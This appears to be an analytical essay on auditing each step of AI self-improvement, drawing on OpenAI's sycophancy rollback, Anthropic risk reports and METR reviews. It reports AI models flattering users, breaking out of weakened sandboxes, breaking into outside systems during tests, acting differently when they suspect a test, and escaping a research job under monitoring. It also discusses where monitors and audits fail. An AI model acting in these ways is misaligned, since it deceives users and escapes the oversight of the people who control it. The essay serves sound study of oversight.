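Testing each change separately could not have revealed such a combination, but OpenAI had also tested the complete update. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh good scores against the testers' vague impression. It released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

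OpenAI did compare the candidate with its predecessor, so the case does not show that it audited too rarely. But it did not measure what had got worse, and the fault probably raised the score on one of the measures it did use, whether users liked the answers. An open-ended search for differences between the two versions' answers might well have found the fault, because the change was large enough for the public to notice within days. OpenAI afterwards decided to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when the scores are good.

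Because OpenAI had kept the previous model, it could undo the step in a day without knowing exactly which change was responsible.

### When a report must be revised

A company that has published a safety assessment has to decide when a change makes that assessment out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out rules for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will revise its report on a model if it has good reason to believe that the grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. This could happen because further training has materially changed the model's abilities, because OpenAI has connected the model to its systems in a riskier way, or because of a serious incident.

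For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the report. It need not do so if

- the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update,
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

The first exception uses the last report as a fixed baseline, so small changes that wouldn't count alone can eventually add up to a material one, though much depends on what OpenAI considers material. The third exception, in the EU's code, has some protection against long chains of comparison because the "safe reference model" must normally have been through a full assessment itself. A medical device cleared under the 510(k) procedure can serve as the standard for the next one without having had a full assessment.

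OpenAI's framework says that the company "may" run lighter tests when it releases a model with a small update, to see whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. The framework sometimes covers models that the company uses internally, but only for the risk that they get around oversight. It therefore does little to guarantee an audit of each step of self-improvement inside the company.

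When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it has to record its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might stop being valid. Someone auditing each step of self-improvement could start with those conditions when examining the next version.

### Checks by date

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report covers the models the company had on 15 July, including unreleased ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise examined the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, whether or not the companies had released the models.

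Checks scheduled by date can cover models that are never released to the public, and a company cannot avoid them by describing a change as minor. But the schedule does not depend on how much has changed. If a company completes a round of self-improvement every week, a check every six months covers 26 rounds, and an overseer who finds a fault still has to work out which round introduced it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low, and argued that this also applied to future models within a specified scope. Under such a rule, a developer makes a new assessment when a step produces a model outside the scope. This fits the argument for auditing changes better than reassessing on set dates does. The rule works only if the definition of the scope accounts for the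 changes that matter and someone checks each new model against it.

### How Anthropic compares its models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. It cites experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the current models. The tests are a final audit. The support from earlier models has the form of the induction argument, and it is weaker if tendencies can change suddenly with scale.

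Anthropic also runs successive models through the same tests. In one of them, the sandbox is deliberately weak, and the test records how often a model uses passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), gives the results:

| Model | Scenarios with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
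| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between Mythos 5 and the two later models is too large to be chance in any reasonably sized test, since about 20 scenarios per model would usually be enough to detect it. Distinguishing 3.3% from 3.1% with the same reliability would take about 120,000 scenarios per model, so the table is not good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5.

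It also does not show which change in training brought the rate down. Anthropic released at least one other model, Mythos 5.1, between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and each may have gone through many rounds of training. Anthropic's diff tool might help identify what changed inside the models. A rate of 3.1% of scenarios may still be unacceptable for an agent that works on thousands of tasks a day. However, a weakened sandbox makes the behaviour easier than it should normally be.

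Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and Mythos 5.2 behaved well whenever it suspected one but was otherwise as unsafe as Mythos 5, then Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test about 92% of the time to produce these figures. This is an extreme case, and real improvement probably explains much of the fall in unsafe behaviour, but the rates alone cannot rule it out.

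### METR's review of the evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to low, from "very low" in February, because several models had broken into outside systems during tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

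METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

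If a model is safe partly because its abilities are limited, each successful step of self-improvement weakens that reason, as critics of Christiano's plan pointed out. Low risk in July 2026 is therefore a poor starting point for arguing by induction that later models will be safe.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The reviewed section concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning threshold and believed it had not reached that threshold, but METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

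### Cost and delay

No developer has published the cost of auditing every step and the cost of one late audit for the same system. The available figures come from different kinds of check:

| Check | Effort | Time until the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring during research | about 20% of the inference computation it monitors | 15 minutes to notice the escape of 20 September; 2.5 hours more to stop the job |
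| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days of access | before release |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | 186 pages | 1 month after the date it covers; METR's reviews followed after 14 and 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's search of old test records | about 481 million transcripts | about 7 months after one incident |

Monitoring is by far the fastest check, but it cannot replace an audit of what a round changed. Its cost grows with model use, not with the number of steps. OpenAI says its tighter security also brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but doesn't give an amount.

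Outside evaluation is too slow to run in every round. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a small number of its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If the company in the 50-round example gave outsiders ten business days per round, one round after another, the evaluations would take 500 business days, or about two years. A single evaluation at the end would take two weeks. A company could instead run an inexpensive automatic search for differences in every round and reserve outside evaluation for larger changes.

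When a check happens late, a developer may build newer models before it learns of a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. By then it had developed several newer models without knowing about the incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as serious.

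Both kinds of audit would miss some faults because those faults are not in the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were missing for eleven months. Comparing two models' answers or activations would not have revealed this, so a check of each round also has to cover the safeguards around the model.

Reviews can arrive after the developer has released a newer model. In May, METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February report. By the time METR published its verdict on the July models in November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

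### What outsiders cannot see

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, to assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. This would let outsiders examine individual steps of AI self-improvement, which they can hardly do now. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic began giving six METR staff such access in October and has no right to veto the publication of their risk analysis.

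Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers cannot check how the conclusions follow from the evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

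SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Better access would do least to answer the objection about authority, because an evaluator who sees every step but cannot stop one can only inform the people who decide whether to proceed, and others if the company allows it.

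Outsiders also know very little about how often these gates reject anything. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had at other times asked for more data before its final review. Outsiders can't tell whether two requests for delay indicate a strict gate or a lenient one without knowing how many models the committee reviewed and how many candidates OpenAI's own staff had rejected earlier.
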